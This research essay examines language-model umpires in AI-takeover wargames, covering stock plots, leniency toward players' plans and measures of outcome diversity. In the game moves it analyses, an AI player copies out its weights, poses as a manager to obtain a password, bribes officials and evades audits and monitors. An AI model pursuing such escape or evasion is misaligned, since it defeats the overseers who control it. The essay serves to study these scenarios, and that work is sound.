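In a takeover game, Dr. Sharma matters mostly because of her job, and her name may be harmless. Replacing "Anya Sharma" with a random name after each game ended would not change any ruling. Replacing it during the game might have some effect, since models seem to associate certain characters with each other and a different name could bring in a different colleague.

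A single approachable scientist gives the AI someone within reach and makes her judgement important to the company's safety. A company could instead require two people in different departments to approve anything the AI asks for, or let the AI communicate only through forms that a rotating team reviews. These arrangements fail in different ways and call for different precautions. If the umpire keeps supplying the scientist, it chooses the company's weak point without either player asking it to.

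The 12% figure is for one name, so it doesn't show how often this role appeared. Other scientists could have played the same part in many of the remaining games. The most common name appeared in 26.5% of Hamilton and Mimno's stories, but "keeper" appeared in 48.1% and "lighthouse" in 51.2%. Counting only names would have missed much of the repetition.

Varying the characters' names doesn't necessarily vary anything else in a story. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models. With ordinary prompting, two characters picked at random from one model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time. When the researchers banned each model's 20 favourite names, those names nearly vanished, but new favourites partly replaced them. For example, Google's Gemma produced 44 characters called Hemlock. Another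 method removed most of the repetition by keeping a running count of names and steering the model away from common ones. Yet one version of it lowered the average similarity between stories by only 0.013, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Every story had to include the same five images in the same order, which would have kept the stories somewhat alike whatever the characters were called, so the researchers don't claim to have varied the plots.

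A designer who notices Dr. Sharma and bans her name may therefore get a Dr. Hemlock with the same job. That would make the repetition harder to spot, because a name is much easier to search for in ten thousand transcripts than a role.

### When the narrator also scores the players

Engels and colleagues also looked for patterns in the AI players' strategies. They had Gemini 2.5 list the general strategies in a random sample of 100 of the Narrator's summaries. They merged these by hand into eight categories, then asked the Narrator to score how closely the AI player had followed each one. The 13 models had roughly similar profiles, which Engels and colleagues suggest may be why more capable models didn't win more often as the AI.

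The Narrator may have caused some of the similarity. If it retold unusual plans as familiar ones, the summaries that Gemini 2.5 read would have lacked the unusual parts, and so would the eight categories based on them. The Narrator then applied those categories to games it had already narrated. A plan that fitted none of them could only get low scores or be forced into the nearest category.

The players themselves may also have been alike. They all had the same goal, the same opening situation and the same limit of five actions a month, and models from different companies often give similar answers. In another wargame, Lamparth and colleagues' simulated teams of officials rarely disagreed among themselves. To test the two explanations, a second model could sort the lists of actions that the players wrote before the Narrator retold each month, without seeing any narration. If the lists varied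 much more than the summaries, the Narrator must have narrowed the range of actions.

### Events that come back in other words

Plots can repeat even when no two runs share a sentence. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the first part of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. GPT-4 wrote 100 endings, and none resembled Kafka's. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 used a bakery as a landmark.

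To measure this kind of repetition, Xu and colleagues cut a story off at various points and had a model write 20 new continuations from each cut. For every event in the original story, GPT-4 then judged whether something similar happened in each continuation, ignoring names and small details. If p_ij is the share of continuations from cut j that contain event i, the event's score is

SG_i = −Σ_j λ^j log p_ij / Σ_j λ^j, with λ = 0.9,

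where the sums run over all the cuts before the event. SG stands for *sui generis*, Latin for "of its own kind", and a higher score means a more unusual event. An event that comes back in half of the continuations from every cut scores 0.69, and one that comes back in a twentieth of them scores 3.0. Since λ is less than 1, early cuts count for more. It is a worse sign if the model keeps inventing the same event when it has hardly any story to go on.

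Across 100 stories from an online forum and summaries of television episodes, events in the human versions scored much higher than events in versions by GPT-4 and Llama 3. When GPT-4 continued Llama 3's stories, the scores rose by only 0.6 to 1.6 points, while the gap between Llama 3 and the human writers was more than 6. These models are old, but the result suggests that the overlap between different companies' models extends to plots.

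The comparison with people is less fair than it looks, because Xu and colleagues compared many model continuations of each story with only one human version. They therefore measured how rarely models produce what one person wrote, but not how often people repeat each other. If a hundred people had to finish Kafka's story without having read it, many would probably have the policeman give directions.

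The policeman's helpfulness may matter more to a wargame than the left turn, because players constantly ask the umpire's characters for things such as a warrant, a meeting or access to a server room. If those officials nearly always agreed, institutions would look more cooperative than they are, even if the wording varied. But the evidence comes from one short story and one old model, and no one seems to have counted how often officials in a takeover game refuse.

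### Happy endings that arrive early

Model-written stories also tend to go well for the people in them. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024) finds that models' plots are more uniformly happy than human ones, reach their turning points sooner and contain fewer setbacks. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) examined 11,800 stories by OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini, 50 for each of 236 countries. The plot hardly changed from country to country, though the settings did, with fjords in Norway and olive trees in Palestine. Usually, someone who lives in or returns to a small town finds the community in mild trouble, organises an event, and brings everyone back to their traditions.

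A takeover game set in Beijing could likewise differ from one set in Washington mainly in surface details. But the prompts in this study gave the model only a nationality and a length, and an umpire has much more information to draw on.

*Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how soon a reader could guess a story's ending. Starting about a tenth of the way in, one model wrote 100 possible endings after each sentence, and another checked how many matched the actual ending. The table's second column shows how often guesses made in the last fifth of the text were wrong. The third shows how much of a rise in uncertainty remained after the next few sentences.

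| Stories | Wrong guesses in the last fifth | Uncertainty kept after a peak |
|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* fiction | 61% | 52% |
| Amateur, selected | 31% | 39% |
| Amateur, unselected | 38% | 35% |
| Ten leading models | 22% | 23% |

The models' stories revealed their endings earliest and resolved their open questions fastest. Xu and colleagues had found something similar in older models, whose surprising events were often followed immediately by predictable ones. Amateur writers' stories were closer to the models' than to the *New Yorker*'s, so skill explains part of the gap. The guesses also came from a model, which may find model-written stories easier to predict. Sui and colleagues checked the measure on a small sample, asking five experienced readers to rate the tension in six generated stories, and the ratings broadly agreed with it.

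Scores from model judges didn't reflect the problem. On a popular creative-writing benchmark, a Claude model gave stories by three leading models between 82 and 84 out of 100 and the *New Yorker* stories 79. None of the benchmark's 22 criteria was about tension. A researcher who asks a model whether a batch of simulated takeovers is rich and surprising could be falsely reassured in the same way.

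A predictable ending is a fault in a game when it becomes clear before the players' moves have settled it, because the last few turns then make no difference. If the AI already controls the power grid by the sixth turn of eight, everyone should be able to see how the game will probably end. An umpire that resolves each crisis in the turn after it begins would also hide the cases in which several unsolved problems accumulate.

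Models also write unhappy endings when the set-up points towards them. Snow Globe's umpire narrated a war in most games when both leaders had hawkish instructions. A takeover game opens with an ambitious AI and a nervous company, which may be enough to overcome the tendency to end in reconciliation. But that opening may also lead the umpire to another stock plot, the thriller.

### Narrators that protect their plot

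An umpire can keep a story on its usual course by refusing to let the players change it. The best evidence is from *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which turned 100 film synopses into interactive stories. One model narrated each story while another played a character from the film and tried to skip ahead or break the rules of the story world. A third model checked every reply and ended the run if the narrator contradicted an established fact, broke a rule of the plot or failed to deal with what the player had done.

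Narrators could block an action if they acknowledged it and explained why it failed, but they often blocked actions without doing so. In the game based on *From Russia with Love*, the player sends a message, and the narrator replies that the player has deleted it unsent. In *Casino Royale*, the player points out two suspects to security, and the narrator makes both vanish. In *Predator*, the player starts a ship's self-destruct sequence, which stops to wait for a confirmation that nobody had mentioned.

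Failures of this kind occurred in between 11% and 31% of runs, depending on the narrator. GPT-5.2 had the highest figure, but its games averaged 33 turns, which gave it many more chances to fail, and its rate was about one failure per hundred turns. Kimi K2.5 had one of the lowest figures, 11%, but its games averaged only three turns, so its rate per turn was about four times as high. A cooperative player didn't prevent these failures. With GPT-4o mini as narrator, they occurred in 13% of runs with a difficult player and 18% with a cooperative one, although the cooperative runs also lasted twice as long.

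Ma and colleagues had asked for some of this steering. They told narrators in the prompt that advancing the plot mattered more than obeying the player, and gave them the next plot point to aim for. Engels and colleagues gave their Narrator nearly the opposite instruction. The film games therefore show that models can override a player clumsily to reach a plot they were given. It is still unknown whether an umpire with no script does the same to reach a plot it tends to produce. A human author who narrated the *Iron Man* game under the same kind of pressure dealt with all 19 of the player's moves and reached every plot point without a conflict. That was one person in one game, but it shows that a narrator can steer a story without ignoring the player.

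In a takeover game, this failure would be hard to tell from an honest ruling. Suppose that in the first month the government orders the company to shut down its AI. The umpire might rule that the order gets stuck in court because courts are slow, or because a shutdown that early would leave nothing to narrate, and the transcript would read the same either way.

### Conventions to look for in takeover stories

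None of the studies of plots looked at takeover games, so the points below are hypotheses about where stock plots would do the most damage. Each describes something that makes a good story and would also change what researchers learn.

The first is the lone scientist. Dr. Sharma may be an example. If one person always makes the decisive choice, games will tend to favour precautions aimed at individuals, such as training staff to resist manipulation, and will undervalue precautions that spread authority among several people. If the hypothesis is right, a lone scientist will still turn up when the scenario has given every important decision to a committee.

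Thrillers also tend to include a warning that comes in time. Someone notices an odd bill or a strange line in a log, and the humans get one chance to act. An umpire that adds such a warning to every game would make monitoring look better than it is, because monitors would always have something to find. It could also make people look worse than they are, if a manager usually ignores the warning. Researchers could check whether warnings come later, or not at all, when the company in the scenario has hardly any monitoring.

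Another stock plot is the decisive confrontation, in which the AI tries to take control and either wins or loses. A real loss of control might have no such moment. Companies and ministries could hand over one routine decision after another until taking them back was impractical, and no single month would look like a takeover. An umpire whose stories tend to build to a climax might never narrate this, or might add a showdown to it.

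Designers can write this last convention into a game themselves. Engels and colleagues told every participant in the opening text that "everything will be decided in the next 5 months", and their game ends with a yes-or-no question about escape. If all their games built towards a break-out attempt, the Narrator would be only part of the cause. Anyone testing whether the umpire produces a stock climax should first remove that climax from the prompt.

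### Real regularities and human habits

Some of these patterns might be accurate. AI companies employ scientists who work closely with their models, and intruders leave traces in logs. If real incidents often begin with one employee noticing something odd, a realistic umpire would sometimes narrate this.

A habit can start from something true and still exaggerate it. Léo was the most common name both in Mozo Quesada and colleagues' French stories and in the French birth register they used for comparison. But 16.6% of the models' characters had the name, about 24 times its 0.7% share of registered births. Similarly, an umpire could be right that employees sometimes spot break-ins but wrong to have them do so in nine games out of ten. Company records could help check how often employees spot break-ins, but not whether a final confrontation with a superintelligent AI is realistic or a cliché.

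Human umpires also have conventions. Rettberg and Wigers point out that Hallmark's television films repeatedly told much the same story long before language models existed. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising admitted to pushing their games in particular directions, and a wargamer who grew up on the same films as everyone else may well choose the same scientist and the same showdown. The fair comparison for a model's hundred games is a hundred games run by people, rather than an ideal umpire with no habits. Researchers have never made that comparison for takeover scenarios.

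People have one advantage over a model umpire because they remember their earlier games. A facilitator who has used the ignored engineer in three sessions will probably get tired of her, and the regular players certainly will.

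## Leniency towards the players' plans

An umpire with favourite plots may also let some plans through too easily. Suppose the AI in a takeover game plans to pose as an engineer's manager and talk her into resetting a password. If the umpire gives this a 75% chance and a trusted reference gives it 60%, the umpire is lenient by 15 percentage points. For any move,

leniency = umpire's chance of success − reference chance of success,

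and a negative result means that the umpire is strict. An umpire's overall leniency is its average over many moves. The reference might be a rulebook, the player's own estimate, the judgement of human experts or records of real events. These can disagree, so a figure for leniency means little without the reference behind it.

A lenient umpire is generous in every run, so futures in which a plan falls apart at an early step become rare.

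### The players' odds, the rulebook's and the models'

Epstein's test of umpiring methods has two reference points for comparison, the average chance of success that the scripted players claimed (58.5%) and the average under the rulebook for the same moves (74.3%). The last column of the table shows how often a plan would work if it needed five independent steps, each with the average chance of success.

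| Source of the odds | Average chance per move | Five steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Players' own claims | 58.5% | 7% |
| Free, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.2% | 14% |
| Semi-rigid, Opus 5 in an agent program | 69.1% | 16% |
| Semi-rigid, Opus 5 called directly | 71.4% | 19% |
| Rulebook | 74.3% | 23% |
| Free, Opus 5 in an agent program | 74.5% | 23% |
| Semi-rigid, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.3% | 24% |
| Panel of four | 75.4% | 24% |
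| Free, Opus 5 called directly | 77.0% | 27% |

All the model umpires were lenient when measured against the players' claims, by 9 to 19 points, but compared with the rulebook they ranged from 7 points stricter to 3 points more lenient. The fact that most moves succeed under a model umpire therefore isn't enough to show that the model is lenient, because the rules were about as generous without a model.

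The rulebook is probably generous because of its modifier. The difficulty formula reproduces the odds that players state, so the extra 16 percentage points must come from the bonus for having more pros than cons and the adjustment for resources. Each point on a 20-sided die is worth 5 percentage points, so the modifier averages about 3. If a player had already considered those advantages when stating the odds, the modifier counted them twice. But the scripts may also have understated the plans' chances, and the players' claims are no more authoritative than the rulebook's numbers.

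The panel's average difficulty was 5.91, against 9.29 for the rulebook, but its average chance of success was only 1.1 points higher. Comparing difficulty alone would therefore make the panel look far more lenient than the rulebook. Epstein hopes the planned human rulings will show whether the umpires' generosity towards the players is "calibration or leniency".

### How leniency builds up over a plan

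A move with a 74.3% chance of success is about a quarter more likely to succeed than one with a 58.5% chance. The difference compounds when every step of a plan must succeed. A five-step plan would succeed 23% of the time instead of 7%, more than three times as often, and a ten-step plan would succeed about eleven times as often.

Leniency has almost no effect on a plan that needs only one success in five attempts. Raising the chance of success per attempt from 58.5% to 74.3% raises the plan's chance from 98.8% to 99.9%. Takeover games contain both plans like this and plans in which every step must succeed. An AI may need only one of five employees to open an attachment, or it may have to steal a password, copy itself, hide the copy, pay for servers and avoid a search.

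Real steps vary in difficulty and are rarely independent. An umpire that has just ruled in a player's favour may find the next step more plausible, which would make the whole chain succeed more often than the table suggests. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) describes a small failure of this kind in a simulated household. A model with access to records of similar actions predicted that an agent would pick up a soap bottle, but the command did nothing. The model had overgeneralised from the actions that worked. This single example was chosen to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

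### Whom leniency helps

An umpire may be generous to one side or to everyone. Suppose an AI needs five steps to escape, one a month, and each month the company runs an audit that would end the plot if it succeeded. The reference chance of success is 58.5% for each step and 20% for each audit. The table shows what happens if the umpire adds 15.8 points, which is the gap between the rulebook and the players' claims.

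| Moves that get the extra 15.8 points | Chance that the AI escapes |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| The AI's | 7.4% |
| The company's | 0.7% |
| Both sides' | 2.5% |

In this example, leniency towards both sides barely changes the ending, although too many hacks and audits would still succeed. But the AI escapes about ten times as often when the umpire favours the AI as when it favours the company.

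The order in which the umpire resolves moves can matter even more, and a lenient umpire gives a bigger advantage to whoever goes first. Suppose the AI tries to copy itself out in the same month that the company tries to cut its network connection, and each move has a 74.3% chance of working. If the umpire resolves the copying first, the AI gets out 74% of the time. If the umpire resolves the cut first, the AI gets out only if the cut fails and the copying then works, which happens 19% of the time. With a less lenient umpire who gives each move a 58.5% chance, the AI would get out 58.5% of the time if the copying came first and 24% of the time if the cut did.

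*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models were more likely to accept a user's counterargument when it came as a follow-up than when they saw both positions together. If players can appeal against a ruling, the umpire may therefore favour whoever speaks last.

An umpire can also favour whoever is acting by underestimating how much everyone else will resist. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu et al., 2026) tested this with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write secret orders that take effect together. A rules engine supplied the true results. A small model trained on past games predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time when given everyone's orders, but only 20.8% of the time when given one player's. Models also overestimated how often plans would succeed. A takeover umpire sees every player's move,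 like the model given everyone's orders. But it also has to work out how the police, cloud providers and courts would respond when nobody is playing them, and in that task it is more like the model given only one player's orders.

### Telling leniency from similar habits

An umpire can rule generously for several reasons, and researchers can tell them apart by changing one detail of a move and asking for another ruling. A sycophantic umpire will raise the odds of success when a player sounds confident or expert. An umpire that relies on players' estimates will raise the odds when the player writes 80% instead of 50%. An umpire biased towards happy endings should raise them when the same technical move serves a good cause. An umpire that is insensitive to the quality of a plan will hardly lower the odds when somebody adds a fatal mistake to it.

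The best evidence on wording comes from Call of Cthulhu, a horror role-playing game with rules about which risky actions need a dice roll. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as umpires on 5,376 player statements. On average, the models waived 9.26% of the rolls that the rules required and demanded a roll in 0.08% of the cases that needed none. If a typical roll succeeds half the time, waiving that many raises the average chance of success by nearly 5 percentage points.

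The models made errors on 3.6% of plainly worded statements, 9.6% of those in which the player claimed expertise, and 17.1% of those with specious reasoning, such as a claim that rough bricks make a wall easy to climb. GPT-5.4 did worst with specious reasoning, failing 43.1% of the time. The overall error rate depended on which model was the umpire. It was 14.3% for GPT-5, rose to 18.2% for the newer GPT-5.4, and fell to 7.2% for GPT-5.5. Claude Sonnet 5 had an overall rate of 3.1%.

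This is strong evidence that wording can affect a ruling, but the imbalance between lenient and strict errors is less certain. Only 768 statements needed no roll, and they described routine, risk-free actions that were easy to rule on correctly. Borderline actions might have produced more strict errors. Chen and colleagues also left out persuasion and intimidation because human umpires disagree about them, and an AI trying to escape might use those more than climbing. In a matrix game, a good reason is supposed to improve the odds, so the umpire errs only if it fails to check whether the reason is true and relevant.

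Model umpires can also be too strict. *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated fantasy game in which a separate model checks each action before the game master responds. The checking model usually refused forbidden actions even when players begged, lied or claimed authority, though Llama 3.3 allowed them much more often than Gemma 2. It also refused to let a player shoot an arrow at a ghost, because ghosts aren't physical, and stopped a female character from exploring alone but let a male character do so. Three of the nine experienced players who tried the game doubted that the refusals were legitimate, yet six found the checks easy or fairly easy to get around. The models are now old, but the example shows that an umpire can be too strict with unusual plans and still be too lenient with players who word their plans skilfully.

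A taste for happy endings is harder to detect, because people disagree about which outcomes are likely. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, avoided the need for a right answer by asking models separately for the chance that something succeeds and the chance that it fails. Their measure is

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

A model that gives a project a 65% chance of success and a 45% chance of failure has a skew of +10. Of 16 models, 14 leaned towards success, by up to 16.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards failure, by 5.1 and 7.7 points. The skew disappeared when the scenario stated the actual rate of success, so it seems to arise when a model has to estimate the probability itself. Flattery doesn't seem to explain the skew, since it changed by less than 2 points in the two models tested when the question was about the user instead of a stranger.

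Skew shows only that a model's answers are inconsistent, and a consistent model can still be too generous. Skew also doesn't predict Epstein's results well. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a skew of +4.2 and Opus 4.6 leaned towards failure, which suggests that Gemini would give better odds than the newer Opus 5. It did under semi-rigid umpiring, but Opus 5 was more generous under free umpiring. The change of version may explain part of this, but the umpiring method matters too.

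In a takeover game, an umpire that favours happy endings might be lenient towards the monitor and strict towards the AI, because the AI's escape is a success for the AI but a disaster for nearly everyone else. Its optimism therefore need not help the player who is moving. Researchers could test this by asking the umpire to judge the same file transfer twice, against the same security, describing it once as an engineer's backup and once as the AI's escape. Any difference between the rulings would have to come from the purpose of the transfer or from who was making it.

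Trusting the players' estimates is a separate problem, especially when the players are models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that every model tested overestimated its chance of solving programming tasks. An umpire that accepted such estimates would pass on the players' overconfidence, even if it added no generosity itself. Epstein's free umpires and panel followed the stated odds only loosely or not at all, so overconfident estimates probably don't explain much of their generosity.

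### Generous graders

Researchers have studied models as graders far more than as umpires, and many of these graders are lenient. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five models scored work on merchant risk an average of 0.46 points higher than 26 payment-industry experts did. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) found that four of five models graded more leniently than human experts, while the fifth, GPT-5.4, was stricter by about one point.

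Other graders are harsher than people. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade its own reports, and its scores were slightly lower overall than the human evaluators'. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites work in which models gave essays lower marks than people did and penalised minor errors that people let pass. An umpire therefore can't be assumed to be as lenient as graders are on average, because whether a grader is more lenient or harsher than people depends on the model and the task.

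Susceptibility to wording is more likely to carry over, because a plan is also a piece of persuasive writing. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) finds that even strong models have several biases unrelated to an answer's quality. Kim and Khashabi found that models were more likely to accept a user's objection when it included detailed reasoning, even if its conclusion was wrong. An umpire may be more susceptible than a grader in one respect, because a grader can often check an answer against a source, while an umpire can't look up whether an invented company's firewall would have stopped the AI.

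An umpire's failure to detect mistakes could matter more than its average generosity. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested models as judges of feedback on 366 incorrect high-school programs. The models accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. If an umpire let 96% of sound plans and 75% of unsound ones succeed, a player whose plans were sound half the time would succeed in 85.5% of moves. A player whose plans were sound 80% of the time would succeed in 91.8%, only about 6 points more, despite making sound plans 30 points more often.

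*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) reviews evidence that model graders avoid the ends of a scale. An umpire with this tendency would be too lenient towards hopeless plans and too strict towards excellent ones. These errors could cancel out, so measuring only its average leniency could miss the problem.

### A narrator told to be strict

Engels and colleagues wanted stronger models to do better as the AI in their takeover game, so they limited players to five actions a month and told the Narrator to be strict. They instructed it to fail an AI that merely announces it is copying out its weights, but to let the AI succeed if it gives an "extremely detailed plan including the server ids and commands" that the monitor's plan would not stop. They also told the Narrator to give a player with a better strategy a clear advantage, even if that makes the game unfair.

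These changes made little difference. Engels and colleagues rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. More capable models scored higher as the monitor, but roughly the same as less capable models when playing the AI.

The instruction may still have made the Narrator stricter. Engels and colleagues tested whether ability led to more escapes, and if the instruction had lowered every AI's chances equally, the line would have moved down and stayed flat. Cho and Koshiyama tested an instruction more directly by warning GPT-5.4 about optimism and asking it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, about a third of its skew. An instruction to be strict may therefore reduce leniency without removing all of it.

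The scores may be flat because the models were about equally good at escaping. The Narrator scored their strategies as broadly similar, and five months may be too short for skill to make much difference. But the models differed widely in general ability. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, the strongest player was rated 274 points above the weakest, which means that people would prefer its answers about 83% of the time.

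The other explanation is that the Narrator didn't reward skill at escaping. Its instructions may have contributed to this by treating detail as a sign of quality. A weak model can invent server names and commands as easily as a strong one, and the Narrator had no real network to test them on. The monitors' results suggest it didn't ignore quality altogether, since something about the better monitors' plans helped them win. But it could still have been better at judging defence than attack, or the weaker monitors could have made mistakes that were unusually easy to see.

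To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could remove the models' names from the plans that strong and weak models wrote when playing the AI. Security experts would estimate each plan's chance of success against the same monitor's plan, given the same facts about the company. The Narrator would then rule on each plan many times. If the experts gave strong and weak models' plans similar odds, the players were probably about equally good. If the experts gave the strong models' plans clearly better odds but the Narrator gave both groups the same odds, the Narrator's rulings were obscuring a difference in skill. Both explanations could be partly true, in which case the gap between the groups would be smaller in the Narrator's rulings than in the experts' estimates.

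The researchers should also include plans with a known flaw. They could take a sound plan and write two flawed versions of the same length, each with a step that depends on a connection the company cut a month earlier. One would be plainly worded, and the other would include confident but irrelevant technical detail. The drop in success rate from the sound plan to the plain flawed one would measure the umpire's sensitivity to quality, and any recovery in the embellished version would measure the effect of wording. With 100 separate rulings on each version, a fall from 70% to 50% would be about three standard errors, enough to distinguish from chance.

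## Measuring how varied a set of simulated futures is

Researchers have to compare complete runs to measure how varied an umpire's games are, because tests on single moves can't show this. The result depends on which features they compare. The table shows two invented runs of the game set in 2029.

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "An odd charge flickers on the billing page." | "Nobody has opened the March invoice." |
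| Characters | A junior engineer whose manager won't listen | A night-shift accountant whose director won't listen |
| Cause | The AI uses a contractor's password | The AI uses a contractor's password |
| Turning point | The company ignores a warning | The company ignores a warning |
| Rulings | The AI hides its copy at the first attempt | The AI hides its copy at the second attempt |
| Ending | Takeover in month 7 | Takeover in month 8 |

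The two runs have the same plot, even though they might not share a single sentence. Their characters play the same role, though their jobs differ. One ruling is different, but it only delays the ending by a month.

Measures of wording would miss this. In the Kafka experiment by Xu and colleagues, a model could phrase the policeman's directions in dozens of ways and still send the man down the second left every time. A common measure of wording, distinct-2, divides the number of different two-word sequences in a set of texts by the total number. When Sui and colleagues had a model write 100 possible endings for each story, distinct-2 had a correlation of only 0.31 with how often those endings missed the real one.

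A coding sheet, a fixed list of questions that someone answers about every run, measures the plot more directly. Questions about characters should cover traits and roles rather than names. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) takes this approach to ordinary short stories and finds that characters written by models are more likely than human-written ones to fit a type and to change over the story. A sheet for takeover games could record whether the AI relies on a sympathetic insider, regardless of the insider's name.

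Measuring how much causes and turning points vary requires a list of possibilities that doesn't come from the umpire's own stories. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) builds five scenarios for the future of AI partly by morphological analysis, which breaks a problem into a few main questions, lists the possible answers to each, and combines them. The same method could produce a coding sheet with questions such as how the AI first got access it shouldn't have had, who noticed, and which decision nobody could reverse. Four questions with five possible answers each would distinguish 625 plots, though some combinations would make no sense.

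### The effective number of endings

Once every run has a code, researchers can count. The entropy of the endings in bits, H, is easier to interpret as an effective number,

D = 2^H,

which is the number of equally common endings that would give the same entropy. Ecologists describe the variety of species in a forest in the same way.

Suppose 80 of 100 runs end in takeover, 10 in a negotiated pause, 5 in continued human control and 5 in a war that stops AI development. The entropy is 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.1 × 3.322 + 2 × 0.05 × 4.322, or about 1.02 bits. Since 2 to the power of 1.02 is about 2.0, this set of four endings is only about as varied as a set split evenly between two.

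The same figure can describe very different sets, so it helps to report more than one. A general formula, in which p_i is again the share of runs with ending i, lets researchers choose how much weight rare endings get:

D_q = (Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1−q)).

At order q = 0, every ending that occurs counts equally, so D_0 is the number of distinct endings. As q approaches 1, D_q approaches 2^H. At q = 2, the result depends mostly on the common endings.

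| Endings in 100 runs | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 50, 50 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80, 10, 5, 5 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

A security team looking for unusual routes to takeover might care most about order 0. Someone who plans to draw conclusions from three transcripts should look at order 2, because those three will probably be similar.

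The distinct-output count in *NoveltyBench*, distinct_k, is an order 0 measure. It is the number of different groups among k outputs. To form the groups, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues compared each new output with one random member of each existing group and put it in the first group that matched. If none matched, they started a new group. The count depends heavily on k. In the example with four endings, 10 runs would show 2.5 of them on average, and 100 runs would nearly always show all four. So two umpires' counts are comparable only if they umpired the same number of games.

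All these numbers also depend on how finely the coding sheet divides the runs. If the sheet splits "takeover" into five kinds, the same 100 transcripts may look much more varied. A figure for one umpire means little by itself, and a comparison between umpires is fair only if the coders used the same sheet for both.

### Runs that are partly alike

Sorting runs into groups treats two runs as either the same or completely different. The Vendi score, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, allows for degrees. The researcher chooses a measure of similarity, which is 1 for identical runs and 0 for runs with nothing in common, and puts the similarity of every pair of n runs into a table K with n rows and n columns. If λ_1 to λ_n are the eigenvalues of K/n (numbers that summarise how the table's rows overlap), then

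Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i).

The score ranges from 1, when all the runs are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common. If the runs fall into groups, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between groups, the score equals the effective number at order 1. *Cousins of the Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to other orders, and orders below 1 are more sensitive to rare types.

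In an example with three runs, the AI bribes an official in two of them. Those two runs have a similarity of 0.8, and the third has nothing in common with either. The eigenvalues are 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07, which give a score of 2.3. If a coder had to sort the runs into groups, the score would be 1.9 with the two bribery runs merged, or 3 with them kept apart.

The Vendi score can detect differences in variety that average similarity, though simpler, misses. Suppose coders record two things about each of 100 runs: whether the AI escapes by bribery or hacking, and whether the game ends in takeover or a pause. Under umpire A, 50 runs go from bribery to takeover and 50 from hacking to a pause. Under umpire B, each of the four combinations occurs 25 times. If the similarity between two runs is the share of these two answers that match, the average is about 0.5 for both umpires. The Vendi score is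 2.0 for A and 2.8 for B, because under A the method of escape always determines the ending.

Many studies of repetition, including the one that found many river metaphors for time, average the similarity of embeddings. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested that average and 20 other measures on sets of 10,000 items. They varied how many topics a set covered, how evenly the items were spread across them, or how far apart the topics were. They then checked how well each measure's ranking of the sets correlated with the true order, with 1 being a perfect match. On sentences from Wikipedia, Graph Entropy, which first links the items into a network, did best, with an average correlation of 0.88. The Vendi score reached 0.77. The average did worse than both, and the researchers recommend against using it.

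This ranking may not carry over to takeover games, because their transcripts are much longer than sentences and a study might have a hundred of them rather than 10,000. Su and colleagues also found that results changed with the embedding model, and that a model built to detect style couldn't measure variety of meaning. A Vendi score based on the coding sheet doesn't need an embedding model, since the similarity between two runs can be the share of answers they have in common.

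Researchers can also avoid similarity scores by asking which of two stories is closer to a third. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) did this in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* with short stories by ten models and by amateur writers on Reddit. Two people judging the same three stories agreed 86% of the time. The best automated method, which first broke each story down into themes, actions and outcomes, agreed with people 82% of the time.

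When the reference story and one candidate came from the same model, that candidate usually won, in most cases 80 to 90% of the time. When the reference and one candidate were both by people, the human candidate won only 31% of the time. But each model counted as a single author, while the human stories came from many people. The same test would work on umpires. Coders could read one of umpire A's runs, then choose between another of A's runs and one of B's, with the players' moves the same in all three. They should pick A's about half the time unless the umpires have recognisable habits.

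### Endings that never turn up

No measure of variety can include an ending that didn't occur. If an umpire produces an ending with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is

(1 − p)^n.

An ending with a 1% chance per run has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 runs and a 5% chance of never appearing in 300. If an ending never appears in n runs, we can say with 95% confidence that its probability under that umpire is below about 3/n. So if 100 runs produce no negotiated pause, one could still occur in up to about 3% of games.

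A team can also estimate the chance that its next run will produce an ending it hasn't seen. If f different endings each occurred exactly once in n runs, that chance is roughly f/n. With six such endings in 100 runs, the chance is about 6%, so the team should probably do more runs.

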